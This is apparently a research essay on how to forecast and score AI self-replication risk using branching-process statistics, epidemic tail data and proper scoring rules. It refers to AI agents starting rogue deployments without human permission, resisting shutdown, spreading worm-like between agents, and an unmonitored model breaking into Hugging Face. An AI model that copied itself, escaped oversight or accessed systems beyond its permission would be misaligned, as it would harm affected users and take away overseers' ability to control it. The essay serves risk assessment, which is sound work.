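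Many independent introductions also bring the total number of copies close to its mean, as long as hardware does not run out. At R = 2 with Poisson offspring, about 100 introductions reduce the standard deviation of the total to 10% of its mean. In the most uneven case, where each copy has a 10% chance of making twenty successors and otherwise makes none, the same reduction takes about 1,800 introductions. The mean could therefore guide planning at an agency that oversees thousands of releases, but not at a company that makes only one.

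Decision theory also gives a reason to use a mean, but of losses rather than successors. The standard way to compare uncertain options is to weight each possible loss by its probability and add up the results, so a 1% chance of losing 1,000 machines counts the same as a certain loss of ten. People who dislike risk would consider the gamble worse than losing ten machines. A risk is therefore at least as bad as its expected loss, whether people are neutral about risk or dislike it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses this to avoid having to decide how cautious a society should be.

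### One outcome that may be permanent

The mean is useful to people who can offset bad outcomes with good ones. A developer who makes one release sees only one outcome. In the most uneven case, the lineage will probably die out, and otherwise it will grow far beyond its expected size.

Repeating a gamble does not make the mean a good guide if the bad outcome is permanent. Suppose each release adds 20% to a society's wealth but has an 8.2% chance of starting a lineage that destroys everything. This is the chance of take-off in the most uneven case. Expected wealth grows by 10% per release. After 20 releases, expected wealth is about seven times the original, but there is an 82% chance that nothing is left. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) compares such choices to Russian roulette, where ordinary cost–benefit analysis fails because a player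 who loses cannot play again.

An economist could answer that the example averages the wrong quantity. If losing everything is much worse than the amount of money lost suggests, then an expected loss that counts this extra harm is already enough reason for the society to stop. But someone then has to put a value on ruin, and if that value is infinite, any chance of ruin outweighs everything else.

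When tails are heavy, the mean may also be impossible to estimate. If a power law has an exponent of one or less, its mean is infinite, and the sample average keeps growing as data come in. Taleb and colleagues treat variables with exponents up to 2.5 as unforecastable in practice. They write that, for an exponent of about 1.13, an average needs 10^14 observations to be as reliable as one from 30 observations of a normal distribution. The error rule given earlier for power laws suggests a few million, so their figure may be far too high, but even a few million is more AI releases than anyone will have to study.

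Small errors in the growth rate R become very large errors in the outcome. If R is equally likely to be 1.8 or 2.2, the expected number of copies in generation 20 is 3.6 million, compared with 1.05 million if R is 2, the average of the two.

### The dispute over COVID-19 forecasts

These objections come from an argument about pandemic forecasts. In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (June 2020), Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner listed predictions that had missed badly. One model predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. Planners thought New York might need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but on 10 April 18,569 patients were in hospital with the virus. Ioannidis and colleagues blamed poor data, models in which everyone mixes equally with everyone else, and the sensitivity of exponential formulas to small errors, among other causes.

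Taleb and colleagues replied that the forecasters would have been wrong even if their numbers had come true, because a single number poorly describes a quantity with such a heavy tail. They also argued that precaution does not need a forecast. For example, a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill gets off the plane before takeoff without estimating a crash rate. For risks that multiply and threaten a whole society, they would require evidence of safety before accepting the risk, rather than evidence of harm before acting.

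The two sides were closer than this suggests. In the final version of their paper, Ioannidis and colleagues agreed that serious modellers use a full probability distribution, and that acting on the worst case is legitimate until better data arrive. The two sides disagreed mainly about how much harm precautions do. Ioannidis and colleagues wrote that seat belts cost almost nothing, but a long lockdown may be like fire insurance priced above the value of the house. They argued that anyone who plans for the extremes of a disease should also consider the extreme harms of the countermeasures. The same objection would apply to a plan to stop an AI lineage by shutting down large parts of the internet.

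Forecasts that give a distribution instead of a single number can also be badly wrong. Gelman (2020), in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, pointed out that Ioannidis had himself estimated in April that fewer than 40,000 Americans would die that season. By the end of June, about 123,000 had died. Gelman agreed with Taleb that point forecasts are close to useless, but added that distributional forecasts are "really hard". *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of case numbers. During the growth phases of three waves, ranges that should have contained the true number 95% of the time contained it less than half the time. Forecasters of a growing AI lineage would also be forecasting during growth, and with less experience.

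### How heavy is the tail of epidemic deaths?

Taleb's side relied on *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020), which covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. Their average death toll is 4.9 million, while the median is 76,000. The Black Death caused 39% of the deaths, and the four worst epidemics together caused 82%.

"Tail risk of contagious diseases" (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) fits a power-law tail to the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths. The exponent is about 0.62 (the paper reports its reciprocal, 1.62, as the tail index), so an epidemic ten times as deadly is only about four times as rare. Because the exponent is below 1, the mean is infinite. No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so the paper also caps the distribution at 7.7 billion deaths. With the cap, the mean for epidemics above the 200,000 threshold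 is 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the data.

The evidence for an infinite uncapped mean is weaker than it looks from the estimate of 1.62 alone. The standard error is 0.52, so the 95% range runs from about 0.6 to 2.6, and any index below one gives a finite mean. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data could make the mean finite. They also changed every death toll at random by up to 20%, and the index stayed above one in all 10,000 repetitions. But this tests only the effect of errors in the records, not how much the index might have differed if history had produced a different set of 25 large epidemics.

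Ioannidis and colleagues objected that the 72 epidemics are only the most noticed ones, and that thousands of others might have killed more than 1,000 people. Taleb and colleagues answered that the statistics of extremes is meant for studying extremes. Both points can be right. Suppose 2,000 outbreaks, instead of 72, killed more than 1,000 people, and the same 25 killed more than 200,000. The chance that an outbreak with more than 1,000 deaths reaches 200,000 then falls from 35% to about 1%, but the exponent stays the same because it depends only on those 25.

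Missing large epidemics would be a more serious problem. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) notes that between the Japanese smallpox epidemic of 735 and the year 1485, the list contains only the Black Death. The list also lacks ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people. Taleb and colleagues had shown that random subsets of the list give similar exponents, but resampling cannot account for epidemics missing from the list.

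Corral also found that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, fits the data equally well. The fitted exponent is 0.34 if the tail starts at 33,000 deaths and 0.45 if it starts at 360,000, and it passes one at the highest starting points. A true power law would give about the same exponent at every starting point. The choice of distribution greatly changes the expected toll. For an epidemic that has already killed a million people, the expected final toll is 21 million based on the average of past cases, 109 million under the log-normal, and infinite under the power law.

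Capping the power law makes the mean finite, but its value then depends heavily on how the cap is applied. *Moments of undersampled distributions* (Corral, 2024) kept Cirillo and Taleb's exponent and varied only how the probabilities fall towards a cap of eight billion deaths. The mean for epidemics above 200,000 deaths ranged from 2.7 million to 29.9 million deaths. In the version with the highest mean, about one such epidemic in 700 kills everybody, which adds more than 11 million to the mean. A record of 25 large epidemics is too small to show whether one in 700 is right. Corral concluded that the real difficulty is the shortage of data on the tail, whether or not the mean is infinite.

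There is still a theoretical reason to expect a heavy tail. At the threshold of R = 1, outbreak sizes have the power-law tail described earlier, with an exponent of 0.5. Corral suggests that control measures may push large epidemics towards this threshold, because societies respond more strongly as deaths rise. If defenders responded to an AI lineage in the same way, they could produce a similar tail.

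### Averaging the machines held

For AI copies, part of the quarrel dissolves once forecasters average the right variable. Suppose that there are one million suitable machines, that R is 2 while machines are plentiful, and that a lineage which takes off eventually fills the pool. The four distributions compared earlier at R = 2 have the same expected counts in early generations, but not the same expected number of machines in the end:

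| How copies reproduce | Expected copies in generation 10 | Chance of take-off | Expected machines eventually held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy makes exactly two | about 1,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 |
| Poisson distribution | about 1,000 | 80% | about 800,000 |
| Steady copying, with removal at half the rate | about 1,000 | 50% | 500,000 |
| Nine in ten make none, one in ten makes twenty | about 1,000 | 8% | about 80,000 |

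The last column is one million multiplied by 1 − *q*. (If removal continued after the pool filled up, the lineage in the third row would level off at about half the pool, and its figure would halve.)

Without a limit on machines, surviving lineages in the last row would average 12.8 million copies in generation 20. There are only a million machines, so most of those copies could not exist. R^*n* is the correct mean as long as even the largest lineages have free machines to spread to, and it becomes misleading once they don't.

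If each machine held does the same amount of harm, expected harm already accounts for *q*. A forecaster who projected R^*n* up to the size of the pool would overstate the harm twelvefold in the last row. One who reported only *q* would leave out how much harm a successful lineage does. Taleb and colleagues similarly object to using probabilities alone. They note that insurers hedge using the expected shortfall, which is the average loss when losses exceed some threshold, rather than the probability of exceeding it.

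The distributions matter less when there are many introductions. With fifty independent introductions, at least one take-off is almost certain even in the most uneven case. The expected number of machines held is about 986,000 in that case and practically a million in the other three rows. Multiplying the single-release figure by fifty would give about four million machines, four times as many as exist. A government that expects many releases can nearly ignore *q* if R is well above one, which supports using the mean.

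A cap on outbreak size can also turn an infinite mean into a usable one. Suppose each copy's number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution and a forecaster thinks R is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. The average outbreak size for a given R is 1/(1 − R), and averaging this over the range gives infinity because values of R near one contribute so much. If no lineage can produce more than a million copies, the average is only about 15, and doubling the cap adds less than one copy. A cap helps less with the epidemic data. Their fitted exponent is well below one, so the rarest events dominate even the capped mean.

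### Harm that does not follow the number of machines

The table's last column measures harm only if harm is proportional to the number of machines held. If harm instead requires a certain number of copies, the value of knowing *q* depends on that number. Suppose a lineage does all its damage once it has twenty-one copies in total. The chance of reaching that size is 10% in the most uneven case, slightly above the chance of take-off, and still about 80% with Poisson offspring. If one copy is enough, the release itself causes the damage, and neither R nor *q* affects it.

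Harm might also grow faster than the number of machines, for instance if a million linked machines could do something that a thousand separate groups could not. That would raise the expected harm but leave the ratios between the rows unchanged, because each lineage still either fails or fills the pool.

A lineage can also do damage before it dies out. At R = 2, lineages that die out average only about 1.7 copies in total with Poisson offspring or in the most uneven case, and two with steady copying and removal. The damage they do is therefore negligible unless a single copy can cause great harm, such as by publishing a stolen secret.

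When R is below the threshold of 1, every lineage eventually dies out, so all the damage happens before extinction and the mean is the right number to use. If every copy does the same damage, the expected total is proportional to the average outbreak size, which depends only on R. The expected damage is 90 times as high at an R of 0.99 as at an R of 0.1, although the extinction probability is 1 in both cases.

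### When the model is wrong

All these calculations assume a correct model. Ord and colleagues argue that for very unlikely catastrophes, the chance of an error in the argument can outweigh everything the argument calculates. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is flawed, one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe happens. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

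Serious flaws are not that rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one and ten papers in a thousand would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also describe a safety argument for a particle collider in New York State that overlooked a source of bias, which no one noticed until the collider had been running for five years. In *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) issued revised code that corrects a mistake and changes their estimated probabilities of global epidemics.

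The objection is most damaging to a forecast that a lineage is safely subcritical. If R stays at 0.8, take-off is impossible and the average outbreak is five copies. But suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is seriously wrong, perhaps because copies improve, and a 30% chance of take-off if it is. The overall chance of take-off is then 0.3%. If take-off fills a pool of one million machines, it adds 3,000 to the expected number of copies, which is 600 times the model's own forecast.

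The possibility of error changes a moderate estimate by a much smaller factor than a very low one. For the most uneven lineage at R = 2, allowing a 10% chance of error, and a 50% chance of take-off if there is an error, raises the overall probability of take-off from 8% to 12%. Ord and colleagues likewise say that their correction matters mainly when the original probability is very low.

One reply is that the 1% and the 30% are guesses, so a critic could choose numbers to produce almost any answer. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of disaster if an argument fails is the hardest part to estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using such rough figures because risk managers often have only contested expert judgments, and waiting is also a choice. The paper adds that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny, so worries about basing policy on minuscule chances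 do not apply.

Independent arguments can reduce the problem. If two unrelated arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the expected number of machines falls from 3,000 to 30. A test showing that copies rarely succeed and a survey showing that suitable hardware is scarce might be nearly independent, but two forecasts based on the same laboratory measurement of R would not be.

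A mistake about the shape of the offspring distribution can change *q* from 0.20 to 0.92 at R = 2, but a lineage whose true R stays below one will die out whatever the shape. Defenders can still be wrong about R itself, so they need a margin. If they estimate R at 0.8, the lineage can keep growing if the true value is more than 25% higher, whereas with an estimate of 0.3 the true value would have to be more than three times as high.

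## How should a forecast of AI self-copying be stated and scored?

Most published statements about AI self-replication describe what a system can do, and a few give a growth rate. None of those discussed here gives the probability that a release will grow into a large population, the figure that anyone preparing for such an event most needs.

### What published statements give

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) studied the ability of AI agents to acquire resources, copy themselves, and adapt to new challenges outside the laboratory. They called this combination autonomous replication and adaptation, and suggested that forecasting it could guide decisions about security and monitoring.

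OpenAI uses the same name in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards. There it means the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The definition combines a capability with an outcome, but includes no number of copies, growth rate or probability. OpenAI treats the capability as a subject for research that does not yet trigger safeguards by itself.

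The definition excludes replication that relies on abilities the framework tracks elsewhere. A model that spread by hacking, as in the tests of Air and colleagues, would therefore presumably come under cybersecurity, where thresholds are also defined by capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the highest cybersecurity threshold because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the framework, so the wording may soon change.

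Other organisations also describe capabilities. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete, working replica on other machines without human supervision. When UK AISI introduced RepliBench in 2025, it concluded that the five models it tested did not pose "a credible threat of self-replication" but were improving rapidly.

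METR came closer to forecasting an event in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR considered the agents' motive and opportunity as well as their ability. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust, and it expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

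However, "plausibly" is not a probability, and one reader might take it to mean 10% and another 60%. METR used similar words for a different risk in November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold.

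Zhou and Freeman give a growth rate, a doubling time of days. They also forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, but they give no probability for this. *AgentWorm*'s figures of 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per infected agent are means. Palisade's simulator gives a count of copies over time, but The Decoder describes it as showing a worst case, which almost no outcome could prove wrong.

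Capability thresholds are useful to developers, who can test a model before release and add safeguards. They are little help in forecasting how often releases will happen or how many will grow, because those also depend on who releases the model and what hardware it can reach.

### The contents of a usable forecast

A forecast of self-copying that others can use and check should include:

- the number of introductions expected in a stated period, and how many copies each begins with
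- R, with a probability for each plausible value
- the share of copies that make no successors
- a measure of the tail, such as the chance that one copy makes twenty or more successors
- the chance that some lineage exceeds a stated size by a stated date
- the growth rate of lineages that take off.

The share of copies with no successors matters because most failed lineages end very early. The tail measure requires forecasters to state how much of R comes from rare, very productive copies, which a small experiment can easily miss. The size of each introduction matters if copies help one another, because a single large release might exceed the critical population even if many small ones would not.

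Introductions may be the hardest part to estimate. Constantin reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. The incident was not a case of self-copying, but it shows that a count of official releases could miss some ways a lineage might start. Estimates based on past incidents can also be too high. OpenAI has since required monitoring of its most capable training runs and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, so escapes from those runs may become rarer.

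Every count also needs a unit, such as infected devices or copies. Nolan describes the forecast of Zhou and Freeman as a doubling of infected devices every few days. If each copy needs 15 television boxes, as in their hardware test, 10,000 infected devices would hold only about 670 copies. The choice of unit doesn't change the doubling time, but it does change a forecast about reaching 10,000.

### "A doubling time of days", rewritten

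The inputs in this example are invented, and only the form of the forecast matters. Suppose a forecaster expects four independent introductions in 2027, spread evenly over the year, with one copy each. The actual number follows a Poisson distribution. A generation takes four days, hardware does not run out, and the number of successors per copy follows a negative binomial distribution with *k* = 0.5. The forecaster is unsure about R and considers three values:

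| | R = 0.5 | R = 1.5 | R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that this is the true R | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of copies that make no successors | 71% | 50% | 38% |
| Chance that a copy makes twenty or more | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 74 |
| Chance of take-off per introduction | 0% | 23% | 50% |
| Doubling time after take-off | none | 6.8 days | 2.5 days |
| Chance that some lineage has 10,000 copies running at once by the end of 2027 | almost 0% | 52% | 84% |

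The 52% accounts for the time a lineage needs to grow. At R = 1.5, the average surviving lineage reaches 10,000 copies after about 19 generations, or 76 days, so an introduction must happen in the first 289 days of the year. An expected 3.2 of the year's four introductions fall in that period. Each has a 23% chance of taking off, so the expected number of lineages that reach 10,000 in time is about 0.73. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.73), or 52%. This is approximate because some surviving lineages grow faster than average and others more slowly.

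Weighting the last row by the probabilities in the first gives 0.3 × 52% + 0.1 × 84%, or 24%. The forecaster could then write, "We expect four introductions in 2027. There is a 40% chance that copies average more than one successor, and a 24% chance that some lineage will have 10,000 copies running at once by 31 December. A lineage that takes off will double every two and a half to seven days."

Only the last of these sentences resembles the original statement. It applies to a lineage that has already taken off, and it would be equally true if a lineage had only a 1% chance of taking off.

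### Average over R last

The forecaster in this example worked out the chance of the event for each value of R, and only then took an average. Averaging R first can give a very different answer. Suppose that R is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3 and that offspring follow a Poisson distribution. Extinction is certain at 0.5 and has a probability of 0.06 at 3, so the chance that a lineage dies out is

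(1 + 0.06)/2 = 0.53.

Half the lineages in this example are certain to die out, so the overall extinction probability is at least 0.5, however high R is for the others. Putting the average R of 1.75 into the formula gives only 0.29, because that calculation assumes every lineage has an R of 1.75, and none does.

Using the average R can also overstate the chance of extinction. If R is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.4, the average is 0.95, which implies certain extinction. The true chance of extinction is 0.74, so about one lineage in four would survive. Averaging causes the same problem in the invented forecast for 2027. The average R there is 1.05, and at that value a typical surviving lineage would need about 470 days to reach 10,000 copies. A forecaster who used the average would therefore put the chance of the event far below 1%, when it should be 24%.

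With several introductions, averaging the extinction probability over R before combining the introductions also causes an error. Suppose the same system is introduced ten times, and its R is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3. If R is 0.5, all ten lineages will die out. If R is 3, at least one will almost certainly survive, so the chance that all ten die out is about 50%. Raising the average extinction probability, 0.53, to the tenth power gives 0.2% instead, because this treats R as if it were drawn separately for each introduction.

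Whether this is a mistake depends on what the introductions share. If the ten introductions involved unrelated systems with independent values of R, 0.2% would be correct. Forecasters should average over any shared factor, such as the ability of one model or the amount of poorly protected hardware on the internet, only after calculating the combined result for all the introductions. In the 2027 example, averaging the chance of take-off separately for each introduction would give 33% instead of 24%.

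### Scoring the forecast

If a forecast gives a probability for a definite event, anyone can score it once the outcome is known. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 24% scores 0.058 if the event does not happen and 0.578 if it does.

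A *proper* scoring rule is one under which forecasters expect the best score when they report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *r*. The expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²,

which is lowest when *r* = *p*. Scoring the plain difference between probability and outcome would not be proper. A forecaster who believed 24% would then expect the best score by reporting 0%, and so would anyone else who thought the event less likely than not.

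A single number can also be a misleading forecast of how many copies there will be. In the most uneven case with R = 2, the expected number of copies in generation 10 is 1,024, but most lineages have none by then, and the 8% that survive average 12,500. The best single number to report is zero if forecasts are scored by absolute error and 1,024 if they are scored by squared error. Neither number shows how large the surviving lineages are, so it is better to score the forecast probability that the number of copies will exceed each of several stated sizes.

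Forecasts of rare events are hard to score with any rule. If an event happens 1% of the time, a forecaster who always reports 1% will average a Brier score of 0.0099, and one who always reports 0% will average 0.0100. If one forecaster reports the true probability and another reports twice that, the expected gap between their scores reaches twice its standard error after about 140 independent forecasts of events with a true probability of 10%. For 1% events, it takes about 1,600.

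The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is also proper, but it penalises a false 0% much more harshly, since a forecaster who gave take-off no chance would get an infinitely bad score if it happened even once. This is a good reason to leave some probability for a mistake in the model. Even with this score, it takes many cases to tell whether 1% or 2% was the better forecast.

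Forecasters can get more cases by also predicting smaller and more common events, such as how many unauthorised deployments companies will report in the next six months, or whether any will reach a second generation. The forecast by Zhou and Freeman for the end of 2026 would be suitable if they added a probability and a definition of a match. They could define a match as a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer reaching all eight machines in at least four of five trials, as GLM-5.2 did. Five trials are too few, though, because a model that succeeds 80% of the time would fail that test about one time in four.

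Question writers must also decide who counts the copies and how the question resolves if nobody finds them. "Some lineage has 10,000 running copies" and "a security agency reports a lineage with 10,000 running copies" are different events, and only the second can be scored reliably. A forecast may also prompt defenders to prevent the event. The probability should account for their likely response, since nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

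### Two forecasters and thirty failures

Suppose Ana believes that copies follow the most uneven pattern with R = 2, so 92% of introductions die out. Ben believes that R is 0.8, so all of them die out. They disagree about whether AI self-copying could get out of control. If one release then dies out, that evidence favours Ben by a ratio of only 1.09 to 1, and the Brier scores are 0.007 for Ana and 0 for Ben.

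If Ana were right, there would still be about an 8% chance of thirty harmless failures in a row. After seeing them, an observer who initially found the two views equally credible would give Ana's about a 7% chance, which is low but not negligible for a risk of this kind. Waiting for the evidence is also dangerous because, if Ana is right, there is a 92% chance that at least one of thirty releases will take off.

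Counting every copy's successors can settle Ana and Ben's disagreement sooner. In Ana's pattern, a copy makes either twenty successors or none. If Ben expects the number of successors to follow a Poisson distribution, he gives a 55% chance that a founder will make between one and nineteen. One founder in that range would prove Ana's pattern wrong. If Ben is right, five releases have a 98% chance of producing at least one such founder.

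That test is quick mainly because Ana and Ben expect differently shaped distributions of successors per copy. It might refute Ana's distribution without showing that R is below one, since she could switch to a less extreme one with the same mean. Suppose instead that Ben expects a similarly uneven distribution, with 4% of copies making twenty successors and the rest none. If he is right, it takes about 35 die-outs to favour his view by 20 to 1. Counting every copy's successors reduces this to about 24 introductions on average.

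A near miss can be much more informative than a quiet failure. Suppose the scored event is reaching 10,000 copies, and defenders shut down a lineage when it has fifty running copies. That lineage scores "no", the same as a founder that never reproduced. But under Ana's view, at least 8% of lineages would reach fifty running copies if left alone, compared with at most 1.1% under Ben's uneven version and fewer than one in a billion under his Poisson version. Even against the uneven version, this near miss favours Ana's view by at least 7 to 1, which outweighs the evidence from more than twenty quiet failures.

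An incident register should record how large each lineage became, how many successors each copy made, and whether the lineage died out by itself or because somebody stopped it. It should also include lineages that failed without attracting attention, because omitting them makes estimates of R too high.

### Is so much detail false precision?

A critic could object that nobody knows the number of introductions, R or *k*, and that multiplying guesses produces a figure such as 24% that looks like a measurement. Officials may remember the figure without remembering that it came from guesses. By this argument, METR's "plausible" and Zhou and Freeman's "days" are more honest than a calculated figure. The COVID-19 forecasts give the critic some support, because those forecasters had far more data and their 95% ranges still failed more than half the time during growth.

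However, researchers could measure that failure only because the forecasters had published numerical ranges. Also, when a forecast leaves out an input, readers have to guess it themselves. Someone who acts on "a doubling time of days" must still assume some probability of take-off, and different readers will assume different probabilities.

Writing down the inputs also shows which of them matter. This table changes one input at a time in the invented forecast, whose original answer was 24%:

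| Input changed | Lower answer | Higher answer |
|---|---|---|
| Generation interval: 8 days or 2 days, instead of 4 | 21% | 25% |
| Expected introductions: 2 or 8, instead of 4 | 15% | 33% |
| Dispersion: *k* = 0.1 or Poisson, instead of *k* = 0.5 | 11% | 35% |
| Chance that R is above one: 20% or 80%, instead of 40% | 12% | 48% |

Changing the generation interval also doubles or halves the doubling time, but it barely affects the chance of a large outbreak within a year, because a lineage has time to reach 10,000 copies at either speed. The doubling time would matter more with a deadline of two months, or to defenders who have to respond after take-off. Forecasters would improve the one-year estimate more by finding out whether R is above one and how unevenly copies reproduce.

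The objection justifies some restraint in how forecasters report the answer. "About one in four, and anywhere from one in ten to one in two under other reasonable inputs" is better than "24%". A forecaster who has no defensible estimate of the number of introductions should give the chance of take-off per introduction and let readers supply the number. Some decisions don't require a numerical forecast. For example, keeping a log of failed releases takes so little effort that a plausible risk is reason enough to do it.
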